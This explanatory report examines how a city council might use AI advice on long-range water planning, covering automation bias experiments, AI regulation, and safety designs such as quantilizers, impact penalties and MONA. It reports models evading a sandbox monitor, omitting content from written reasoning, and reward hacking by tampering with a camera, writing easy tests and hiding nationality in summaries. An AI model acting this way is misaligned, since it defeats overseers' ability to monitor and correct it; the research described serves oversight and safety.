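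When the AI advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8% of the time, and the public 18%. The cadets changed their answers more often when told that their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). The public's rates were nearly the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Military training may explain the difference, but the study didn't test that, and the cadets took part three years after the public, when AI tools were more familiar.

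Kahn and colleagues also probably overstate how often cadets refused correct AI advice. They report that both groups did so in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than over-reliance. Each cadet saw five of the easier pictures, and about 44% of them came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 trials in total. They count 516, nearly all of these, so they seem to have included trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

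Medical experiments have found both mild and severe problems with human review of AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with 25% as the important threshold. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI advice, they moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 errors and introduced 38. Time pressure didn't make the experts give in to bad advice more often, but it made their errors larger.

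The severe result comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
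|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An AI adviser could win a council's trust in much the same way, by forecasting burst mains and household demand accurately for years, and then be wrong about rainfall in the 2070s. The council should still ask for the adviser's record of short-range forecasts, but a good record may make the council less inclined to check the long-range ones.

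The radiologists could at least have found the right answer in the image. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often than experts do. Most council members are not specialists in hydrology, and a fifty-year plan is very hard to check.

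### When a human veto makes things worse

Reviewers can also do damage by rejecting good advice. If all errors matter equally, review improves the results only when:

bad recommendations caught > good recommendations wrongly rejected

Suppose an AI system gives 100 recommendations about pipe repairs, of which 90 are good. Its reviewers catch four of the ten bad ones but also reject nine of the good ones. The city ends up with 85 good decisions, five fewer than it would have had without review. At that catch rate, review reduces the number of good decisions whenever reviewers reject more than four of the 90 good recommendations. If the system improves until 99 in 100 are good and the catch rate stays the same, the limit falls to about one good recommendation in 250.

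Better AI therefore makes a human veto harder to justify on accuracy alone. Doctors may already be in this position. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed patients better with AI than with conventional resources, but doctors and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone.

Some errors matter more than others, though. Stopping one badly sized reservoir could justify a hundred needless arguments about pipes. The calculation also works only if someone can eventually tell the good recommendations from the bad, which is possible for pipes but not for the reservoir.

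Reviewers add the most when they have information the system lacks. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time. It also describes a study in which some judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they used information that it lacked. Other judges made worse decisions than the algorithm, and in sentencing, departures from its advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Reviewers may not be able to tell whether their own overrides come from knowledge or from prejudice.

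Local knowledge can help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. *Fault Lines* (2026) reports an interview participant's account of a British social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary was completely different from the assessment, but the social worker read it and caught the mistake, which might otherwise have led to the wrong care plan. She could do this because she knew the case and could compare the summary with the original. Nobody on the council knows the 2070s in that way, but its engineers know which valves stick and which neighbouring towns break their agreements.

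### What reduces the errors

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. This finding fits the case for setting a failure standard before reading the plan. The council's engineers could also write down which option they expect to do best, and why, before they open the AI system's recommendation. Any disagreement with the recommendation would then be visible, and they would have to explain a change of mind.

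This need not waste good advice. In the 2026 trial with doctors, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion first or second.

Explanations are less reliable. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it only when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which biased AI advice made doctors less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice didn't remove the effect. A council would therefore get more from a claim an engineer can verify in ten minutes than from twenty pages on why the plan is sound. An example is the claim that the trigger for building a recycling plant leaves enough time to build it.

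Practice alone may not help either. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The researchers want the law to require tests of whether human oversight works, which is similar to Green's proposal.

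A council could run such a test itself. An engineer could plant ten errors in a copy of an old plan, such as a construction time that leaves out permits or a demand forecast with the wrong population, and give it to the people who will review the real plan. If they find only two, the council shouldn't count on their review. Ten errors is a small sample, but enough to show when reviewers miss most errors of this kind.

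Even excellent reviewers can judge only what they are shown. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs go to a reviewer, and that public bodies should record who can scrutinise an assessment and what triggers action. If the AI system has discarded three thousand plans, someone working for the council should pick a few at random and ask why they were discarded.

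### Do displays of many futures help people decide?

None of these experiments gave anyone a stress test to read. The closest evidence comes from Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017). *Testing the scenario hypothesis* asked participants to recommend a fishery management strategy that would meet several goals under great uncertainty. All of them explored a large set of strategies with a computer tool, which presented the uncertainty as scenarios to some participants and as a forecast to others.

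The two groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios were more likely to pick a strategy that held up across the whole range of futures. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

This is useful evidence that the way options are displayed affects which one people choose. A council that receives a single forecast from an AI system may choose a more fragile plan than it would have chosen from a table of possible futures. But the experiment didn't measure how well the choices turned out. The robust choice counts as better only if robustness is the right goal, and a defender of expected value could say that the participants paid too much attention to unlikely disasters. The participants also weren't reviewing an AI system's recommendation, and a confident one printed above the table might undo some of the effect.

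Ji identifies the same danger in a philosophical argument about AI advice. A probability or score can make radical uncertainty look like ordinary uncertainty and make a future look more settled than it is. The council should therefore ask to see the results for each future before it sees any overall score.

### Reading the system's reasoning is a weakening safeguard

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer might hope to catch a bad recommendation by reading it. Developers already use AI monitors that read this reasoning, a model's actions or both. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill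 and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than UK AISI expected.

One reason is that models can now do more without writing anything down. The institute gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests solved only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

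Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In another test, the institute told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what software can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the monitor in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The version tested, a pre-release one with its safeguards turned off, refused to try in 64% of all runs.

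OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue, with more intelligent models being harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, while later stages of training can give it more control over what it writes, though the researchers call these measures imperfect.

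The models left things out because testers told them to, so none of this shows that a model has hidden its reasons for recommending a reservoir. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how a model reached its answer. Reviewers can rerun the analysis without the supposed cause, as they can with summaries of a simulation, and this check works whether or not the explanation is honest.

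### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

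Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses by governments, including deciding who qualifies for public benefits, certain uses in policing, border control and the courts, and safety components of critical infrastructure such as the water supply. It doesn't include advice on public policy. Article 14 could therefore cover software that keeps the pressure in the city's mains safe, but would normally not cover a system that recommends spending hundreds of millions on a reservoir.

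These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for the uses in Annex III, until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

Even if the Act did cover the city's plan, it would ask about the AI system and leave most questions about the policy open. It does require things that sound like stress tests, failure standards and a way back, but they mean something different:

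| | What the AI Act asks of a high-risk system | What the council needs to know about the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test | Does the system cope with errors and faults? | In which futures does the plan fail? |
| Failure standard | Does the system meet test thresholds that its developer set in advance? | How many days of water restrictions are too many? |
| Way back | Can someone override the output or stop the system? | Can the city change course once it has started building? |

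A system could pass every test in the middle column and still recommend a plan that leaves the city without water. The Act also can't ensure that reviewers will reject bad advice. It requires organisations to choose competent people, but the bankers and recruiters in the Commission's own study were experienced professionals, and they followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice.

The EU's data protection law has a narrower rule, which generally protects people from significant decisions about them that a machine makes alone and lets them ask for human intervention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that all these legal regimes rely on human oversight as the safeguard, and asks what has to be true of the human for that oversight to be real. The data protection rule hardly matters for the reservoir plan, because the plan isn't a decision about any one person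 and the council takes the final vote.

### Rules outside the EU

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making gives more weight to reversibility. Federal departments must rate each automated system on a four-level scale, which runs from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. At the top two levels, where effects are difficult or impossible to undo, a person must make the final decision, and the department must have a backup in case the system becomes unavailable.

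Requiring more human control when a mistake would be harder to undo is a sensible principle, and a city could copy it. But the directive covers administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a permit, so it would not normally apply to advice on national water policy. It also requires a backup only for the software, not for a policy that turns out badly.

American policymakers also rely on keeping a human in the loop. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) finds this safeguard in both the White House's national framework for AI and state bills that require human review and impact assessments. Spatola thinks the assumption that it preserves accountability needs much closer scrutiny.

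Older planning law, written without AI in mind, comes closer to what the council needs. Under a 2001 EU directive, authorities that prepare certain plans, including many for water management, must assess the plans' likely environmental effects and compare the plans with reasonable alternatives. They must also consult the public, and then monitor the effects so that they can correct unexpected harm early. American environmental law also requires alternatives, which is why the Colorado River study had to include a No Action plan. These laws apply whether a person or a machine wrote the plan, but they don't require authorities to test it against thousands of futures or agree on a standard for failure.

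*Governing with agentic AI*, by an OECD working group of government officials, says that AI capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. Without waiting for new legislation, a city can write stress tests, a failure standard and a trigger for reconsidering the plan into its own procedures or its contract with the AI supplier.

### Should elected people always decide?

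Some people think governments should hand over certain decisions to AI if its advice becomes so good that human review mostly makes it worse. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in November that some employees of the AI company Anthropic expect humanity to give authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. On this view, once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases demonstrably better than any person, refusing to hand over control is irrational and perhaps unethical. Supporters compare this refusal to rejecting self-driving cars. If statistics show that the cars are safer, people who insist on driving themselves cause avoidable deaths.

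Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had earlier spoken of turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

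Amodei rejected the report's account of his views. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimate government or people's right to rule themselves. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. All these companies sell AI that automates decisions, so their public positions are partly commercial, as Amodei said of his rivals.

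The argument from self-driving cars is strong for decisions that resemble driving. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and cars cover enough miles that anyone can compare the crash rates. The city's pipe repairs are similar. If the AI system's schedule clearly reduces leaks and an official overrides it out of pride, residents pay for the wasted water.

The reservoir case differs on both counts. Nobody can show that an AI system's fifty-year plans turn out better than an engineer's, so a council that refuses one isn't knowingly rejecting better advice. Farmers and householders also still disagree about who should lose water first. Amodei's distinction is hard to apply here because writing a plan looks like a task and choosing one is part of governing, but a system that writes only one plan has done some of both.

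The case for elected decision-makers therefore rests on residents' ability to question council members, vote them out and demand that the next council change the plan, even if council members are not better forecasters. This protects residents only if council members understand enough to answer the questions. A council that approves every plan because nobody can follow the analysis has formal authority but doesn't really make the decisions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, worries less about machines seizing power than about people no longer understanding the finance, politics and science that govern their lives.

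In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), Joanna Bryson, who studies AI governance, responds to a journalist who asked how anyone can tell whether a president is in control or simply endorsing a machine's conclusion. She replies that the problem isn't specific to AI, and that the more powerful someone is, the more they need a network around them that holds their power to account. No simple form of surveillance can replace that network. She wants leaders to state where their knowledge comes from so that others can check the sources. A chatbot may cite a source it didn't use to produce its answer, but if someone pays for the time, people can still check whether the source supports the claim.

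Bryson also puts hard questions to several independent models, preferably from different countries. A city could do this cheaply, and its engineers could then check the points where the models disagree. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because models from different companies may have learned from many of the same texts about water planning.

Reviewers should be accountable for refusals too. If a council has to explain in public why it accepted an AI system's plan but can reject one without comment, rejection becomes easier, and the residents who would have benefited never find out. The council could publish its reasons either way, along with how it expects leaks, bills and reservoir levels to change. In ten years, another council could compare those expectations with the records.

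## Can the rules be built into the AI system itself?

Reviewers miss errors, so it would help if the AI system recommended fewer bad plans. AI safety researchers have proposed three designs that roughly match the three rules. A quantilizer picks one of the good plans instead of the best, much as satisficing does. An impact penalty lowers the score of a plan that closes off options, so it favours reversible plans. Approval-based training still optimizes, but for an overseer's judgment of each step instead of measured long-run results. Researchers have mostly tested these ideas on games, small simulated worlds and software tasks, so claims about their value for public policy rest largely on argument.

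### Picking at random from the good plans

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explains the idea. People first choose a set of actions they trust, weighted, for example, by how likely a person would be to take each one. The system sorts these actions by expected value and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. Writing γ(a) for the weight of action a, and ignoring ties at the cut-off:

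chance of picking a = γ(a) ÷ q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 if it isn't

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a version that handles ties by sharing out the remaining chance in proportion to γ.

The method limits harm even if nobody knows where the harm lies. Let c(a) be any cost of action a that the score overlooks, as long as it is never negative. Then:

expected harm = sum of (chance of picking a) × c(a)
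≤ sum of (γ(a) ÷ q) × c(a) = (1 ÷ q) × expected harm of the trusted set

The inequality holds because a quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted set.

Suppose the city trusts 200 plans by experienced engineers and weights them equally. One plan has a hidden flaw that would cost $1 billion and also gives the plan the highest score.

| How the system picks | Chance of the flawed plan | Expected harm |
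|---|---|---|
| At random from all 200 | 0.5% | $5 million |
| At random from the top 10% | 5% | $50 million |
| At random from the top 1% | 50% | $500 million |
| The highest score | 100% | $1 billion |

The two quantilizers cause 10 and 100 times as much harm as the trusted set, which is the most their guarantees allow. MIRI adds that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected value.

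The guarantee is weak if the trusted set contains many bad plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, then asks where trusted distributions would come from. One answer is human behaviour. *When to use quantilization* argues that people may forget to mention some failures when they write an objective, but they shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves. That works for pipe repairs, where the city has thousands of past decisions. For the reservoir, the engineers' plans may all assume the climate of the past. If 20% of them would leave the city without water in a dry 2060s, the upper limit on a top-10% quantilizer's chance of picking one of those plans is 200%, which gives no protection.

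Quantilizers also behave poorly over a series of decisions. If a plan has three stages and the system picks each from the top 10%, a harmful combination can be up to 1,000 times as likely as in the trusted set. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to whole sequences of decisions and shows that computing this version is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

Another worry is that a system looking for a good enough plan could hand the job to a system that maximizes. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would avoid this if such delegation is very unusual in the trusted set. But it isn't unusual in water management, since Brazil has used optimizing software to plan its reservoir releases for years.

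A council would also struggle to defend a fifty-year plan chosen at random. It could instead debate a shortlist of five random draws from the top 10%, but the flawed plan would have about a 23% chance of being on the list. Choosing the highest-scoring plan from the list would also bring back some of the optimizer's curse.

Language-model developers already use something similar, called best-of-N. A model writes N answers, and a scoring program selects the one it rates highest. If the answers are independent, no answer is more than N times as likely to be selected as it was to be written in a single attempt, so best-of-10 has the same tenfold limit as a top-10% quantilizer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies how pessimism about the scores could reduce reward hacking in best-of-N. Its formal model assumes that scoring errors come from unfamiliar features of an answer, which is plausible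 for a water plan unlike any the city has built.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that limiting optimization in general would greatly reduce performance, because it restricts useful planning as much as harmful planning. This objection is strong where people can check the results, but weaker for the reservoir, where nobody can tell whether the top-ranked plan is better than the twentieth.

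### Charging a plan for the options it closes

Impact penalties began as a way to stop AI systems from causing side effects that their designers forgot to forbid. In 2019 Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalizes an action for making other states of the world harder to reach. It resembles the count of end states that a first step leaves open. Turner and colleagues generalized it a year later as attainable utility preservation. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula:

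penalty = |Q₁(a) − Q₁(baseline)| + |Q₂(a) − Q₂(baseline)| + … and so on for every extra goal

adjusted score = score − λ × penalty ÷ scale

Each Q measures how well the system could do on some other goal after taking action a. The baseline is a default action, often doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The scale can be the sum of the Qs under the baseline.

In this invented example, an AI system runs the city's water supply and could later be asked to serve any of three goals:

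| First step | Score | Households | Farms | River wildlife | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: change nothing | – | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Repair leaks | 60 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 15 ÷ 150 = 0.1 |
| Build the large works | 70 | 95 | 50 | 20 | 75 ÷ 150 = 0.5 |

Without a penalty, the system recommends the large works. When λ is above 25, it recommends the leak repairs. But 45 of the 75 penalty points for the large works come from improving the supply to households, which is what the council wanted. The formula penalizes gains as well as losses so that the system has no incentive to manipulate or protect particular abilities. Penalizing gains makes sense for a robot that should not disturb the furniture, but it is an odd way to judge a public investment.

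*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that these penalties protect the AI system's own options. A plan could keep all of those options intact and still leave farmers unable to stay in business. The paper proposes first limiting harm to other people, then letting them pursue their own aims within that limit. For the city, that would mean ruling out plans that break the farmers' limit before comparing the rest.

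Overman and Bayati's new method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, also moves away from the system's own abilities. It replaces each Q with a score from a separate overseer, which can be a smaller AI model or any other program that rates actions. It also adjusts λ after every decision:

new λ = old λ + step size × (loss − target)

The penalty gets stronger after a harmful action and weaker after a safe one, so nobody has to guess the right λ in advance. The researchers tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the possible moves, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 watched for different kinds of harm. These are the averages for ten runs of one game:

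| Method | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safest move | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The 10% target halved the violations and reduced the reward by about 9%, while the 5% target reduced it by about 27%. Rewards varied a lot between runs, so the 15% target probably didn't earn more than having no penalty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also identified the violations, so the test relies on that model's judgment of harm.

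The loss in performance was much larger in a test on 300 software problems. A coding agent wrote a minimal, a moderate and a thorough fix for each, and the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in about half of the thorough ones. Always choosing the thorough fix solved 29.0% of the problems but let a flaw through 55.0% of the time. With a 5% target for flaws, they got through 5.0% of the time, but the chosen fixes solved only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12.0% when always choosing the minimal fix.

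These are good results for a method that lets weak overseers restrain a stronger system, but fifty-year plans violate several of its assumptions. The proof requires a baseline that does no harm, and keeping the old reservoir could leave the city without water. Overman and Bayati reply that the baseline can be the option with the least known harm instead of inaction. In their software tests, four baselines all kept the rate of flaws within 1.1 percentage points of the target. But they had built a harmless option into those tests, and the council may not have one.

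The method also needs to learn which decisions caused harm. If that news arrives D decisions late, the guarantee is:

loss rate after n decisions ≤ target + (k + D + 1) ÷ n

Here k depends on the starting settings. If the city makes one major decision a year and learns the result fifty years later, D is 50. Even with k at zero, the limit is above 100% for the first 51 decisions and takes 1,020 decisions to come within five percentage points of the target. Overman and Bayati also warn that a method for controlling the long-run rate of harm is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

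Finally, the penalty for a water plan would be calculated with the same doubtful simulator as the plan itself. If the simulator overestimates how quickly the aquifer refills, heavy pumping will appear to close off no future options. In response, the designers propose using many overseers, who don't have to agree on what is best. This helps if the overseers rely on different models of the aquifer. But if they all score a harmful plan the same as the baseline, its penalty is zero and raising λ won't stop it.

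### Rewarding steps that make sense in advance

Google DeepMind researchers designed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) for a different problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a system for everything that follows from an action, so the system can learn a series of steps that look harmless one by one but together cheat the score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train the system on one step at a time. An overseer supplies the long view by judging, before seeing any results, how useful the step will be:

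ordinary training: choose the action with the highest (reward now + expected later rewards)

MONA: choose the action with the highest (reward now + overseer's approval)

Suppose a system can recommend either a survey of leaks or a new way of counting water restrictions that leaves out most of them. Neither earns an immediate reward. The survey would add 5 points to later scores, and the new count would add 20 because shortages would no longer show up. Ordinary training favours the new count. If the overseer gives the survey an approval of 6 and the new count an approval of 1, MONA favours the survey. The overseer can give the new count a low approval because they see no good reason for the change, even if they don't detect the trick.

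Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings:

| Task | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Easy tests and poor programs that passed them | Lower measured scores but better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | Summaries that hid the nationality in their tone | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
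| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers had made nationality perfectly predict the "correct" decision, so MONA received less measured reward because it ignored nationality. With ordinary training, a model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this bias. An AI system could slant its summaries of policy options in the same way.

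The newest test found, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), is small. It replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with approval from a program that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The first two rows below come from the original team's released results.

| Training | Tampered with the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
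| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned approval prevented tampering, but the system hardly ever did its job. Heath points out that a system that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The pilot used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might restore performance or bring back the tampering.

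MONA suits long-range policy in that it doesn't require information about how a plan turned out, which nobody can supply for a fifty-year plan. Its main drawback is that the system won't learn excellent strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a blunder. In Go, the final score settles who was right. A council has no such score for a water plan it can't understand, so it gives up less than a Go player would by ruling out such plans.

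However, MONA does not protect against cheating within a single step, and a complete fifty-year plan is a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. The city would therefore ask for separate recommendations on the survey, the land purchase and the small treatment plant. Even then, the system has an incentive to make each step sound better than it is.

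The approval can be no wiser than the overseer, and an overseer who expects rainfall to stay as it is will approve the steps that lead to the tuned plan. The designers reply that foresight doesn't have to be perfect. In the camera task, they added random errors to the approval and could still get good behaviour by letting the system look a few steps ahead. But an error about rainfall that every engineer in the city shares is not random. The designers also suggest putting more effort into approval, for instance by commissioning a research team or opening a prediction market, but they warn that traders might foresee a high score without mentioning that the system will get it by cheating.

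Basing the approval on simulated results instead is risky. Farquhar and colleagues tried something close to this in the loan task. They let a fixed copy of the decision-maker finish each case and used its result as approval, and the hidden signals about nationality came back. Training a planning system on its stress-test scores carries a similar risk, so the council should not let the supplier do it.

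In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first. The UK AI Security Institute's evidence that models are becoming harder to monitor is a reason to be less confident in that advice now.

### Do language models propose cautious policies when asked?

A council can't retrain a commercial language model, but it can ask the model for a cautious plan. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested whether such a request leads language models to propose more cautious, staged or robust policies, or how much the request's wording matters. The closest evidence comes from studies of simpler choices.

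In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between investment portfolios, and every model was averse to risk. But changing the labels or order of identical portfolios, or adding an option clearly worse than another, changed their choices. So a model might prefer the mixed plan partly because it came first in the list.

Models may also avoid options with unknown odds. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the Qwen3 model strongly preferred bets with known probabilities, even with a neutral prompt. A prompt that evoked sadness made this preference somewhat stronger, although sadness weakens it in people. In a separate test of bets with possible gains and losses, a prompt that evoked fear made the model reject every bet. A request that opens with a vivid account of last summer's drought could change the plan in a way that no rainfall data would justify.

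The required form of the answer can also affect the decision. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models problems, such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments, where the right response was sometimes to act, sometimes to ask a question and sometimes to change the constraints. Models could recognise when a problem needed a question or a change, but they also asked questions or changed constraints when they already had good grounds to act. Specifying what the answer had to contain changed some of their decisions. A council that asks for "a recommendation" may therefore get a different decision from one that asks whether to act, wait or gather more information.

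Only one of these comparisons concerned real policy. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared proposals by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o with those of human researchers in ten papers on Chinese social security. The models tended to design ideal institutions that ignored practical obstacles, and a plan that does this is not cautious even if it is staged. Ten papers is a small sample, and both models are now old.

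The council can run the missing test itself by requesting ten plans with each of three wordings: the best plan, a plan that does well enough in most futures, and a plan that is cheap to change. Engineers would then test all thirty plans against the same futures and estimate the cost of changing course in each. If the plans meant to do well enough in most futures fail as often as the others, the wording has changed only how the plans are described. The engineers should also shuffle the order of the options in the background documents, because a preference that depends on the order is not evidence that one water option is better than another.
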